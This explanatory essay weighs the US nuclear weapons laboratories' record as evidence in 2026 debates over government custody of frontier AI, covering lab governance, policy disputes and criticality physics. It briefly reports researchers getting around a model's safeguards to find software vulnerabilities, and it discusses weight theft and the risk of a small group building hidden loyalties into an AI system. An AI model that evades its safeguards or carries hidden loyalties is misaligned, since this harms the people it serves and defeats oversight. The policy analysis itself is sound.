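# Security and safety lapses at US nuclear weapons laboratories as evidence on state custody of AI

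## How the weapons laboratories are run, and what state custody of AI could mean

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three government-owned laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, based mainly in New Mexico. Los Alamos, the oldest, opened in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a weapon, such as the arming and firing systems. The laboratories belong to a larger weapons complex, which processes enriched uranium at Y-12 in Tennessee, assembles and dismantles warheads at Pantex in Texas, handles plutonium and tritium at Savannah River in South Carolina, and buries plutonium-contaminated waste at the WIPP repository in New Mexico.

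Eighty years of nuclear weapons work have left a long record of accidents, near misses and espionage, which people now cite as evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence. A few private companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Some people want the government to take over all or part of that work, partly because they expect a state to be more careful than firms competing for customers. Others think the weapons laboratories' record is good reason to doubt that. Who does the weapons work matters in weighing this record. The government owns the weapons, but most of the people who work on them are not government employees.

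### Owner, operator and inspector

The government owns the land, the buildings, the nuclear material and the weapons. At each laboratory, a contractor hires the staff and directs the daily work, and the government repays its costs and adds a fee. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006. Since 2018 the contractor there has been Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. A consortium that includes the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel runs Livermore, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. A contractor that performs badly can lose part of its fee and eventually the contract. When a contractor is replaced, most of the workforce stays and gets a new employer.

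The Department of Energy (DOE) oversees the contractors and writes the nuclear safety rules. Within DOE, the semi-autonomous National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is in charge of the weapons work. NNSA has a field office at each laboratory, whose staff monitor the work, grade the contractor every year, and approve the safety analysis for each nuclear facility. In that analysis, the contractor lists what could go wrong and which controls prevent it. A different DOE office oversees waste sites such as WIPP.

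At the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a small federal staff oversees a much larger contractor workforce. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, puts the agency's budget at $25 billion a year and its contractor workforce at about 70,000. NNSA's federal staff peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 and had fallen by 236, or 11.9 percent, by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, leaving roughly one federal employee for every forty contractor employees. GAO attributed the decline to presidential directives that limited hiring and to a wave of resignations and retirements. It found losses among nuclear engineers and contract specialists, who do much of the checking. Headcount is a crude measure of oversight, but it has fallen while NNSA has its largest workload since the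 Cold War, a $200 billion program to modernize weapons and infrastructure over two decades.

A private company that wants to run a power reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that can order the reactor to shut down. The NRC does not license the work of the weapons laboratories because of how Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Since the late 1940s, that commission had made the bombs, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress came to see this as a conflict of interest and gave the civilian regulation to the new NRC. The weapons work went to a separate agency that soon became part of DOE. For that work, a single department still sets the production goals, pays the contractor, writes the safety rules and judges whether the contractor has followed them.

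So the owner largely regulates itself, but state environmental agencies enforce hazardous-waste law at the sites. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, sends its own engineers to inspect, holds public hearings and issues formal recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject. The Board cannot fine anyone or close a building, so its influence depends on publicity and on the Secretary's willingness to listen.

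### Safety, security and safety culture

Safety at a weapons site means preventing accidents, such as a fire in a plutonium workshop, a worker inhaling radioactive dust, or an unintended nuclear chain reaction. Security means preventing theft, spying and sabotage. The two often call for opposite measures. A security officer wants few doors and few people who know about the work inside, while a safety engineer wants plenty of exits and accident reports that every similar workshop can read. A site can also do well at one and badly at the other, so its security record is poor evidence of how well it prevents accidents, and vice versa.

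The distinction between safety and security also applies to AI. A company has a safety problem when its model does harm that nobody intended, and a security problem when an intruder copies the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An intruder who has the weights has the model, much as someone with a complete weapon design has most of what its designers know.

Safety culture is the set of shared habits that decide whether people report problems, stop unsafe work and put safety ahead of output. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when a panel of advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to explain why written rules had failed at the Soviet plant. Two organizations with the same rules can have very different safety cultures. If a technician halts a job over a doubtful label and gets a talk about the schedule instead of thanks, the next doubtful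 label goes unmentioned.

Safety culture can't be measured directly. Assessors survey and interview staff, sit in on meetings and watch people work. They also count how many problems staff report, how long known faults wait for repair and how often someone stops a job. Each of these can mislead. A rise in reported problems may mean that more is going wrong, or that people have become readier to speak up. Staff who distrust their managers may also distrust a survey's promise of anonymity. Accident rates can mislead too, because serious accidents are rare enough that a careless site can go years without one. The best evidence often comes from investigations after an accident or a near miss, because investigators can trace who knew what beforehand and what they did about it. There are many such investigations of the weapons complex and far fewer of AI companies, which by itself makes the complex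 look worse.

### The range of state custody

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review essay written after the disputes of early and mid-2026, argues that a single government seizure of a company, which the word "nationalization" suggests, is only the outer edge of a continuum. It argues that the more useful questions are about custody, access and who has the right to decide on releases.

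In the arrangement with the least government control, companies report to the government and let officials test a model before its public release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked partly this way. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the most powerful models disclose their safety-test results and their large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under such a scheme, the company still decides whether to release a model. The government acts as an outside checker, somewhat like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but without the power to withhold a license.

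Control over releases goes further, letting officials delay a model, limit who may use it or require changes before release. The Cairo Review calls this stage "conditional permission" and includes restrictions on releasing weights and a government say over dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. The company still pays for the work and keeps the revenue.

A private firm can also work under state security, as large defense contractors do. Its shareholders still own it, but many of its staff hold security clearances, part of its research is classified and the government gets priority in using its capacity in a crisis. The Cairo Review article considers this the most likely American outcome, because an outright takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that would take time to settle. People often use "soft nationalization" for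 all the arrangements up to and including this one, meaning growing government control over AI companies with no change of owner.

Another form of state custody would copy the arrangement at the weapons laboratories. The government would own the data center and the weights, and an AI company, a university or a consortium would supply the staff under contract. The same engineers might keep working in the same place, but the government would set their funding, deadlines and secrecy rules while also judging their safety. The laboratories' record is most relevant to this form of custody. It is much less relevant to a reporting requirement, which would leave the government outside the work.

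Full nationalization would make the government both owner and employer, and it has never gone that far with the weapons complex. A closer American precedent is airport screening, which Congress took from private security firms and gave largely to federal employees after the attacks of September 2001. Nationalizing AI has so far come up mainly as a contingency. For example, according to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

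These arrangements cannot be ranked in a strict order, because ownership and control do not always go together. A government with a small shareholding in a company may have no control over it, while one that can halt a release on national security grounds has a great deal of control without owning anything. American policy in 2026 included examples of both.

### Where US policy stands in December 2026

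The AI companies remain private, and the federal government has no licensing system for their models. The main formal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry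 had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order sets a threshold only for cyber capabilities and no standard for safety inside the companies, which the White House Accord of September 2026 addresses through voluntary commitments. The order may be less voluntary than it looks. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access whether or not any rule requires it.

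Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it could stop a release without any licensing system. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners who use it to defend computer systems, had fewer. On June 12 the government placed both under export controls, which barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government acted in response to a report in which Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw.

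Anthropic says the alarm was out of proportion because a range of weaker models it tested found the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce". The government published no evidence for its side, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials overreacted or knew something more. The Cairo Review article draws a narrower conclusion that holds either way. It says cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision among themselves, and nobody had settled beforehand who held the authority. Anthropic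 has since promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and it has called for regulation that binds every frontier developer equally.

The government wanted more caution than the company did in the Fable 5 case, but fewer restrictions in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's models were already running on classified systems, under terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those limits removed. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth ordered the department on February 27, 2026 to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defense contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the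 Department of War, then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing the company's model Claude from its systems and forbade other contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the two court cases have had opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On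 October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both episodes concern one company and one administration, and the Pentagon dispute was about military use and had little to do with accidents. Still, they count against assuming that more state control means more caution. The government's requests depended on which officials made them and what they needed the model for.

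Federal shareholding in AI companies has so far been mostly talk. President Trump told reporters in June that a public partnership with the companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By early July OpenAI had floated giving the government 5 percent of the company, in conversations that a person familiar with them called very preliminary (Axios 2026, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). OpenAI hoped other AI companies would hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would put 50 percent of the voting shares of US AI companies into a public fund. The government already holds 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which is a precedent for the smaller stakes.

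Even a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest in deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models, as Axios observed. That is a mild form of the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, and it would arise without the government gaining any say in how OpenAI runs its research.

The Genesis Mission is the closest link between AI and the weapons laboratories. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and assigned it to DOE, which is to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its seventeen national laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories, into one platform for AI-driven research. That December, DOE signed collaboration agreements with two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies contribute models and expertise but keep their model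 weights, while DOE contributes computers, data and scientists. The mission gives DOE no authority over frontier models, but the department that owns the weapons laboratories now has working relationships with the leading AI companies. It also has long experience of hiring private organizations to run secret research on government property.

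## Three positions on state custody of AI

In the month the Genesis Mission began, two scientists affiliated with Los Alamos argued that a defense program from the era before capable AI cannot protect the country by itself (Cook and Pruet, 2025). *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* proposed steps to help the weapons laboratories adapt faster. The paper concerns the government's own defense work, not the broader question of whether the government should also hold the models that private companies now build. The people debating that question do not divide neatly into left and right.

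Some executives have raised the question themselves. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, warned fellow executives in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had sounded less alarmed in March. He said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at every kind of thinking.

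Altman was only musing, but others have worked out arguments that the state should hold frontier AI, that the state should stay away from it, and that who owns it matters less than who checks the owner's work.

### The case for state custody

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument for state custody in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will follow by about 2030. No such government project existed in December 2026. Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks a government project is the least bad option.

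Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft could be enough by itself to justify state custody. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he compares losing a frontier model's weights to the Nazis getting an exact copy of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos. He argues that if Chinese intelligence made the weights its top target, a private company probably could not keep them safe. It would need help from American intelligence agencies, physical protection for its data centers, and rules that researchers would hate: deep background checks, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. A company can write some of these rules into contracts, but the government can also classify the research, so that anyone who discloses it risks prison.

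*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the product of a year's work on a national AI project, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly already penetrated every frontier AI company. It also concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) examines how hard it would be to prevent such a theft, taking wartime Los Alamos as its model of secrecy. The town was left off maps, scientists lived in government housing, and the authorities monitored all their communication with the outside world. Few of today's AI engineers would accept those conditions when they could easily join a startup. Background checks would be slow, and for many people perhaps impossible, since by one measure nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China. Sella Nevo, who led a study of model security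 at the research organization RAND, replies in the same article that only the small groups handling the full weights would need such isolation. The article also describes how even the NSA, a highly secretive agency, began requiring two people to approve sensitive tasks only after the contractor Edward Snowden took its secrets.

Aschenbrenner also worries about who would give the orders. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he thinks no chief executive should command it, just as nobody would give Elon Musk final control of the nuclear arsenal. Courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long held government power in check, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He evidently means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him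 back within days. Someone could accept this argument completely and still expect a state project to have more accidents than a private one, because the argument does not depend on the government being careful.

He also argues that competition could push AI companies, which face the usual commercial pressures, to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. A single project with a comfortable lead over China could use some of that lead to be cautious, for example by delaying a training run for three months when safety measurements were ambiguous. He doubts that regulation could do the same job, because he expects the situation to change every week and the rules to arrive too late. He says leaving it to startups is closer to "praying for the best" than people recognize, though he does not claim that officials would handle it well.

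Aschenbrenner does not expect the government to seize the companies. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. Private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his version would leave far more in private hands than the weapons program does. He acknowledges that such projects can start badly. Enrico Fermi, whose work led to the first nuclear reactor, got $6,000 for his research after months of waiting, and the physicist Leo Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner asks people who study government research how they would make an AI project effective. The laboratories' eighty years of work would be an obvious source of evidence, but his nuclear history covers how the bomb project began and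 who commands the arsenal, not how safely the laboratories have worked since.

A few months after his essay, the idea appeared in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises lawmakers. The report's top recommendation, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, was a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that countries first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power. The freelance journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence threadbare.

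The recommendation is to move quickly, which should be awkward for people who favor state custody because they expect it to be cautious. A similar disagreement appears in an online discussion, *Should we nationalize AI development?* One participant thought that governments care more than companies about harm to outsiders, so the current problem was "ignorance, not indifference". Another answered that the US government's loudest message on AI was about keeping its lead over China.

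*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, meant to keep the benefits of a state project without starting a race. It objects to purely corporate projects on grounds of legitimacy, because a private firm would be making decisions that affect all of humanity, with little guarantee of sharing the benefits. It also warns that states that feel threatened by someone else's project may race in response and cut corners on safety. It argues that putting the largest training runs in one computing cluster, under several decision-makers, would probably make them safer and harder to misuse.

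In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors conclude they will never be profitable, instead of letting them collapse. Their reasons have little to do with China. They note that the founders of both companies set out to protect the public from profit-driven AI and then built huge profit-driven companies themselves. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source rivals give away similar ones. Under the proposal, the research side would become something like a national laboratory under Congress, and the data centers would run like a public water or power utility, with local or regional owners and strict regulation.

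Neither company has failed, so their proposal remains a contingency plan. In June, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the same pair had criticized Sanders's plan for public shareholding because companies that give up stock expect to get back more in favorable policy. They want the public to run the research, and they think that only holding shares in it would corrupt the government.

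Schneier and Sanders cite the national laboratories only as successes, crediting such institutions with advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. They expect Congress to supervise a public AI institution more rigorously than venture capitalists supervise a startup, and public models to be open and transparent. The record of the weapons laboratories can test both expectations, though it is a harsh test of openness because the laboratories have to keep most of their work secret. An AI institution that published its models would avoid that problem but would give up the protection against theft that Aschenbrenner considers essential.

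Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take over the AI companies without paying for them. He argued for this on October 30 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and again three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), because some readers had mistaken it for a plan to rescue investors. Ackerman starts with statements by current and former employees. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to raise the share price, because they cannot see into the companies. Ackerman considers the owners unfit in either case. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction, and control over such a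 weapon as a matter of sovereignty that belongs to the public.

Some of Ackerman's evidence is weaker than his rhetoric suggests. Anthropic is promoting a bill that would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, a hostile reading of a rule about when regulators may step in. His plan would also conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes.

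He proposes to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind President Biden's reporting rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how that might work without a formal seizure. The act lets the president direct the distribution of materials and services essential to national defense. Taken literally, the act might let the government monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training, shutting everyone else out. It is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

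The commission's project would exist to beat China, while Schneier and Sanders want to give up the pursuit of AGI and limit training according to its costs and benefits. A government could own either kind of institution, but there is little reason to think that staff at the two would feel equally free to stop work over a safety concern.

### The case against government control

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, makes the opposing case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He groups nationalization with government shareholdings because both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

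Thierer's main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, and that competing firms find out by trying many and often failing. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. A government that owned or co-owned AI would have to choose which firms and methods to support, and Thierer thinks bureaucracies are better at preserving what exists than at replacing it. In his view, the United States would then lose the advantage that put it ahead of China.

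Thierer also expects political favoritism. His strongest support comes from Alfred Kahn, an economist who found that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with the interests of existing firms. In the late 1970s President Carter appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline fares and routes. Kahn concluded that the airlines' hold over the board was too strong for reform and helped Congress abolish it. As a recent example, Thierer cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

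With AI, he adds, the favoritism would extend to speech. An official who can keep a steel plant open for political reasons could also pressure a company over what its model tells people. Thierer cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, shares this fear of what he calls "Central Government AI". Sacks also dismissed Senator Sanders's shareholding plan as a "stupidity tax", as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute opposed government ownership the same week as Thierer, in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*.

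Thierer's case is mostly about prices, innovation and freedom. When the Civil Aeronautics Board protected the airlines, passengers paid too much and had fewer flights to choose from, but nobody argues that the board caused crashes. Kahn's evidence is therefore not enough to show that state-run AI would be less safe, and Thierer does not really supply the rest of the argument. The accidents and thefts at the weapons laboratories would be natural evidence for it, but he never mentions them. His examples come from airlines, broadcasting, communications and steel.

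Very few opponents of state control mention the laboratories' lapses. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, comes close. In an op-ed for The Hill, he held up the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the weapons program until the mid-1970s, as a warning against nationalizing AI. Erwin wrote that the commission tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and that its hydrogen bomb tests at Bikini Atoll made nearby islands uninhabitable. According to a summary by OODA Loop, he was arguing against a proposal for the government to own AI infrastructure while private firms operated it. The weapons laboratories work the same way.

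Erwin's history has some gaps. He writes that the commission's environmental record so discredited nuclear energy that the government replaced the commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new body took over only civilian regulation, and the laboratories responsible for that record continued their weapons work, which makes the record more relevant to AI than Erwin suggests. His main complaint is delay. He blames the commission for neglecting cheap electricity, and he says government control held back the internet by up to 17 years because the Pentagon limited access to its predecessor, ARPANET. But the Pentagon also developed ARPANET, so the example counts for government control as well as against it.

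A stronger version of the argument predates the AI debate. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* responded to reports that nuclear secrets might have leaked to China. Bill Richardson, then Secretary of Energy, had admitted that laboratory security did not get the priority it deserved in the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s. The conservative think tank called those decades "a stunning record of managerial incompetence". Opponents of state custody could use this argument almost unchanged against the point on which Aschenbrenner is most confident. He thinks the danger of theft may be reason enough for a government project, but if officials neglected the protection of bomb designs for thirty years, they might neglect model weights as well.

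*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the claim that a government takeover of AI is bound to come. It points out that tanks, missiles and the factories that make them depend on electricity, yet no government ran a secret project to invent it. The same goes for steel, explosives and computing. The armed forces bought what they needed from private suppliers and kept their advantage. On this view, people who reason from nuclear weapons to AI are relying on an exception.

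### The case that oversight matters more than ownership

People in the third camp think both sides pay too much attention to ownership. One strand of their thinking, on soft nationalization, starts with what the government would need, which is to keep weights away from rivals, learn early about dangerous capabilities, and have a say in who may use a model for what. The government can get all of this without owning anything. Officials could impose security rules, require approval before the largest training runs, license certain customers or uses, and take seats on company boards. They could also station inspectors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power reactors.

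A full takeover, by contrast, would face all the legal obstacles and require separating AI research from corporations whose other products now depend on it. It might also end the competition that put American companies ahead. So the government will probably add controls one at a time as worries grow, and keep nationalization as a last resort. A weakness of this argument is that it treats AI as an ordinary industry. If officials came to believe that superintelligence was close and dangerous, the expense and lawsuits might not deter them for long.

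That is a prediction about what governments will do. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought ask what would be best. Their question is how many projects there should be, not who should own them. A single project could be a private monopoly, and a government could run several. But they expect any single project to be closely tied to the US government, so most of their reasoning also applies to state custody.

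They find that a merger would have mixed effects on racing. One project would have no domestic competitor to race against, though teams inside it might still race each other. Competition also has benefits, because rival companies scrutinize one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the US lead over China, which would leave more room to slow down at the critical moment. But China might respond by merging its own efforts. And a project that politicians had promoted to the public as the way to beat China would find it hard to pause, even when its lead was long enough to allow it.

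The effect on theft is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so it would attract earlier and heavier attacks, and if it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson think that the government could provide strong security to several companies or make them pay for it. This is the most direct answer to Aschenbrenner, because although companies may well need the state's help against foreign spies, the state can help them without taking over their models.

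Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Few outsiders would have both the technical skill and the motive to expose a lone developer's wrongdoing. The developer would have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall behind, and a small group could more easily build a hidden loyalty to itself into the system. At worst, this could end in a coup. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad" but stress their uncertainty. Their judgment rests partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is below 10 percent. They say that many others put it higher. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in return for even a small gain in safety.

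They are more confident that good and bad versions of either arrangement differ far more than one project differs from several. In a good single project, the central body might do only the basic training and safety testing, then share access with private companies that would adapt and sell the models. In a good version with several projects, a central body might have to approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model. They admit that durability is the weak point, because they have seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful central project from ignoring the checks on it.

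Hastings-Woodhouse proposes what those checks should be if the government takes over AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. She warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and several of her proposals appear to correct weaknesses in the arrangement at the weapons laboratories.

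The most important safeguard is a board of technical experts with statutory authority to approve or reject new training runs. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has the experts but can only make recommendations. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing a risk would not also measure it. Development would stop at fixed points until the staff had made a positive case that it was safe to continue. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause.

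Hastings-Woodhouse gives as much attention to how staff report danger, because technical teams will see it first. She wants the threshold for reporting a worrying capability set well below the one for triggering a pause. Employees could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and the channel would have to resolve disputes, not just record them. Her model for emergencies is CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence messages that the government set up in 1959. According to a declassified CIA history, in its first year it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also suggests a lower legal bar for whistleblowers, who would need only a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

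Both other camps have an answer to this. Aschenbrenner thinks regulators would be too slow once AI starts to improve itself. Kahn's airline story suggests that oversight would fail for another reason, as overseers who work with an industry for years come to see things its way. The same could happen to a binding board inside a government project, since its members would probably come from the small group of people who understand the work. Hastings-Woodhouse's list is a proposal, and its value depends on whether officials under pressure to go faster would leave it in place.

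### Five questions of fact

The three camps disagree partly about values. Accident records can't settle whether a chief executive should be allowed to hold the power of a state, or whether the risk of government censorship outweighs the risk of theft. But the camps also make claims about how institutions behave, and their positions depend on different answers to five factual questions.

1. Did state custody prevent accidents? Supporters argue that an owner with no revenue to chase will take more care. The weapons complex had no customers to win, so its record of fires, contamination and unintended chain reactions is a fair test of whether taking away the commercial motive is enough. A bad record would not prove Erwin right about AI, but it would leave supporters needing some other reason to expect caution.

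2. Did state custody keep secrets? The state's advantage over a company ought to be greatest here, since it can classify research, vet staff and prosecute leakers. If the laboratories lost their most valuable designs anyway, Aschenbrenner's strongest argument would shrink to a claim that companies would lose more. Much would then turn on whether the thieves exploited careless habits, which better rules could fix, or simply recruited trusted insiders.

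3. What caused the lapses? The number of accidents matters less than their origin. Deadlines, secrecy and a department that judges its own work would probably follow AI into government hands. Aging buildings and the peculiar hazards of plutonium would not. Opponents of state control need the causes to lie in government itself, while the oversight camp needs them to lie in arrangements that a better design could change.

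4. Did reforms last? This question bears hardest on the people who think oversight matters more than ownership. Their whole case assumes that a government can build good checks and then keep them when they become inconvenient. The Safety Board and NNSA were both attempts at better checks, and their later history shows whether such attempts survive changes of budget, contractor and president.

5. Are the AI companies better? State custody could have a poor record and still be the safer choice if the private record is worse. Aschenbrenner calls the companies' security abysmal, and Ackerman thinks their owners cannot be trusted at all. Thierer sees a vigorous industry that ordinary taxes and general regulation can keep in line.

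## Criticality accidents and near misses

Criticality accidents are unintended chain reactions that can happen wherever people handle plutonium or enriched uranium. They are the first test of whether state custody prevented accidents. Physicists have understood the danger since the Manhattan Project, and American and Russian specialists have since jointly reviewed the known cases.

### How a chain reaction starts by accident

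A neutron that hits a nucleus of plutonium-239 or uranium-235 can split it. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, some escape through the surface, and nuclei absorb the rest without splitting. The average number of fissions that each fission causes is called k. If k is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. If k is 1, the reaction is "critical", meaning it sustains itself, and if k is above 1, it grows.

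Mass raises k because neutrons in a bigger lump have farther to travel before they escape. For a given mass, a sphere loses the fewest neutrons because it has the least surface for its volume. Thin slabs and narrow pipes lose many, which is why plants prefer to keep plutonium solutions in narrow pipes. Neutrons that leave one piece can enter its neighbor, so two pieces that are safe alone may not be safe side by side. Beryllium, tungsten carbide, water and the human body all reflect escaping neutrons back toward the metal.

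When water mixes with the material, its hydrogen also slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at causing fission. A bare sphere of plutonium metal becomes critical at about ten kilograms, but in a water solution little more than half a kilogram can be enough.

The last additions are the dangerous ones because the number of fissions rises more and more steeply as k approaches 1. If a stray neutron causes one fission in material where k is 0.90, that fission causes 0.90 more on average, those cause 0.81, and so on. The total is 1 + k + k² + ..., which equals 1/(1-k), or 10. At a k of 0.95 the total is 20, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 the chain no longer dies out, so the total has no finite value.

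Suppose a pile of rods has a k of 0.90 and each extra rod adds 0.03. One more rod raises the total number of neutrons per starting neutron from 10 to about 14, a second raises it to 25, and a third to 100. The fourth makes the pile supercritical. If the pile had started at a k of 0.60, three extra rods would have raised the total only from 2.5 to about 3.2. Adding a few rods can therefore be deadly or harmless, depending on the pile's starting k.

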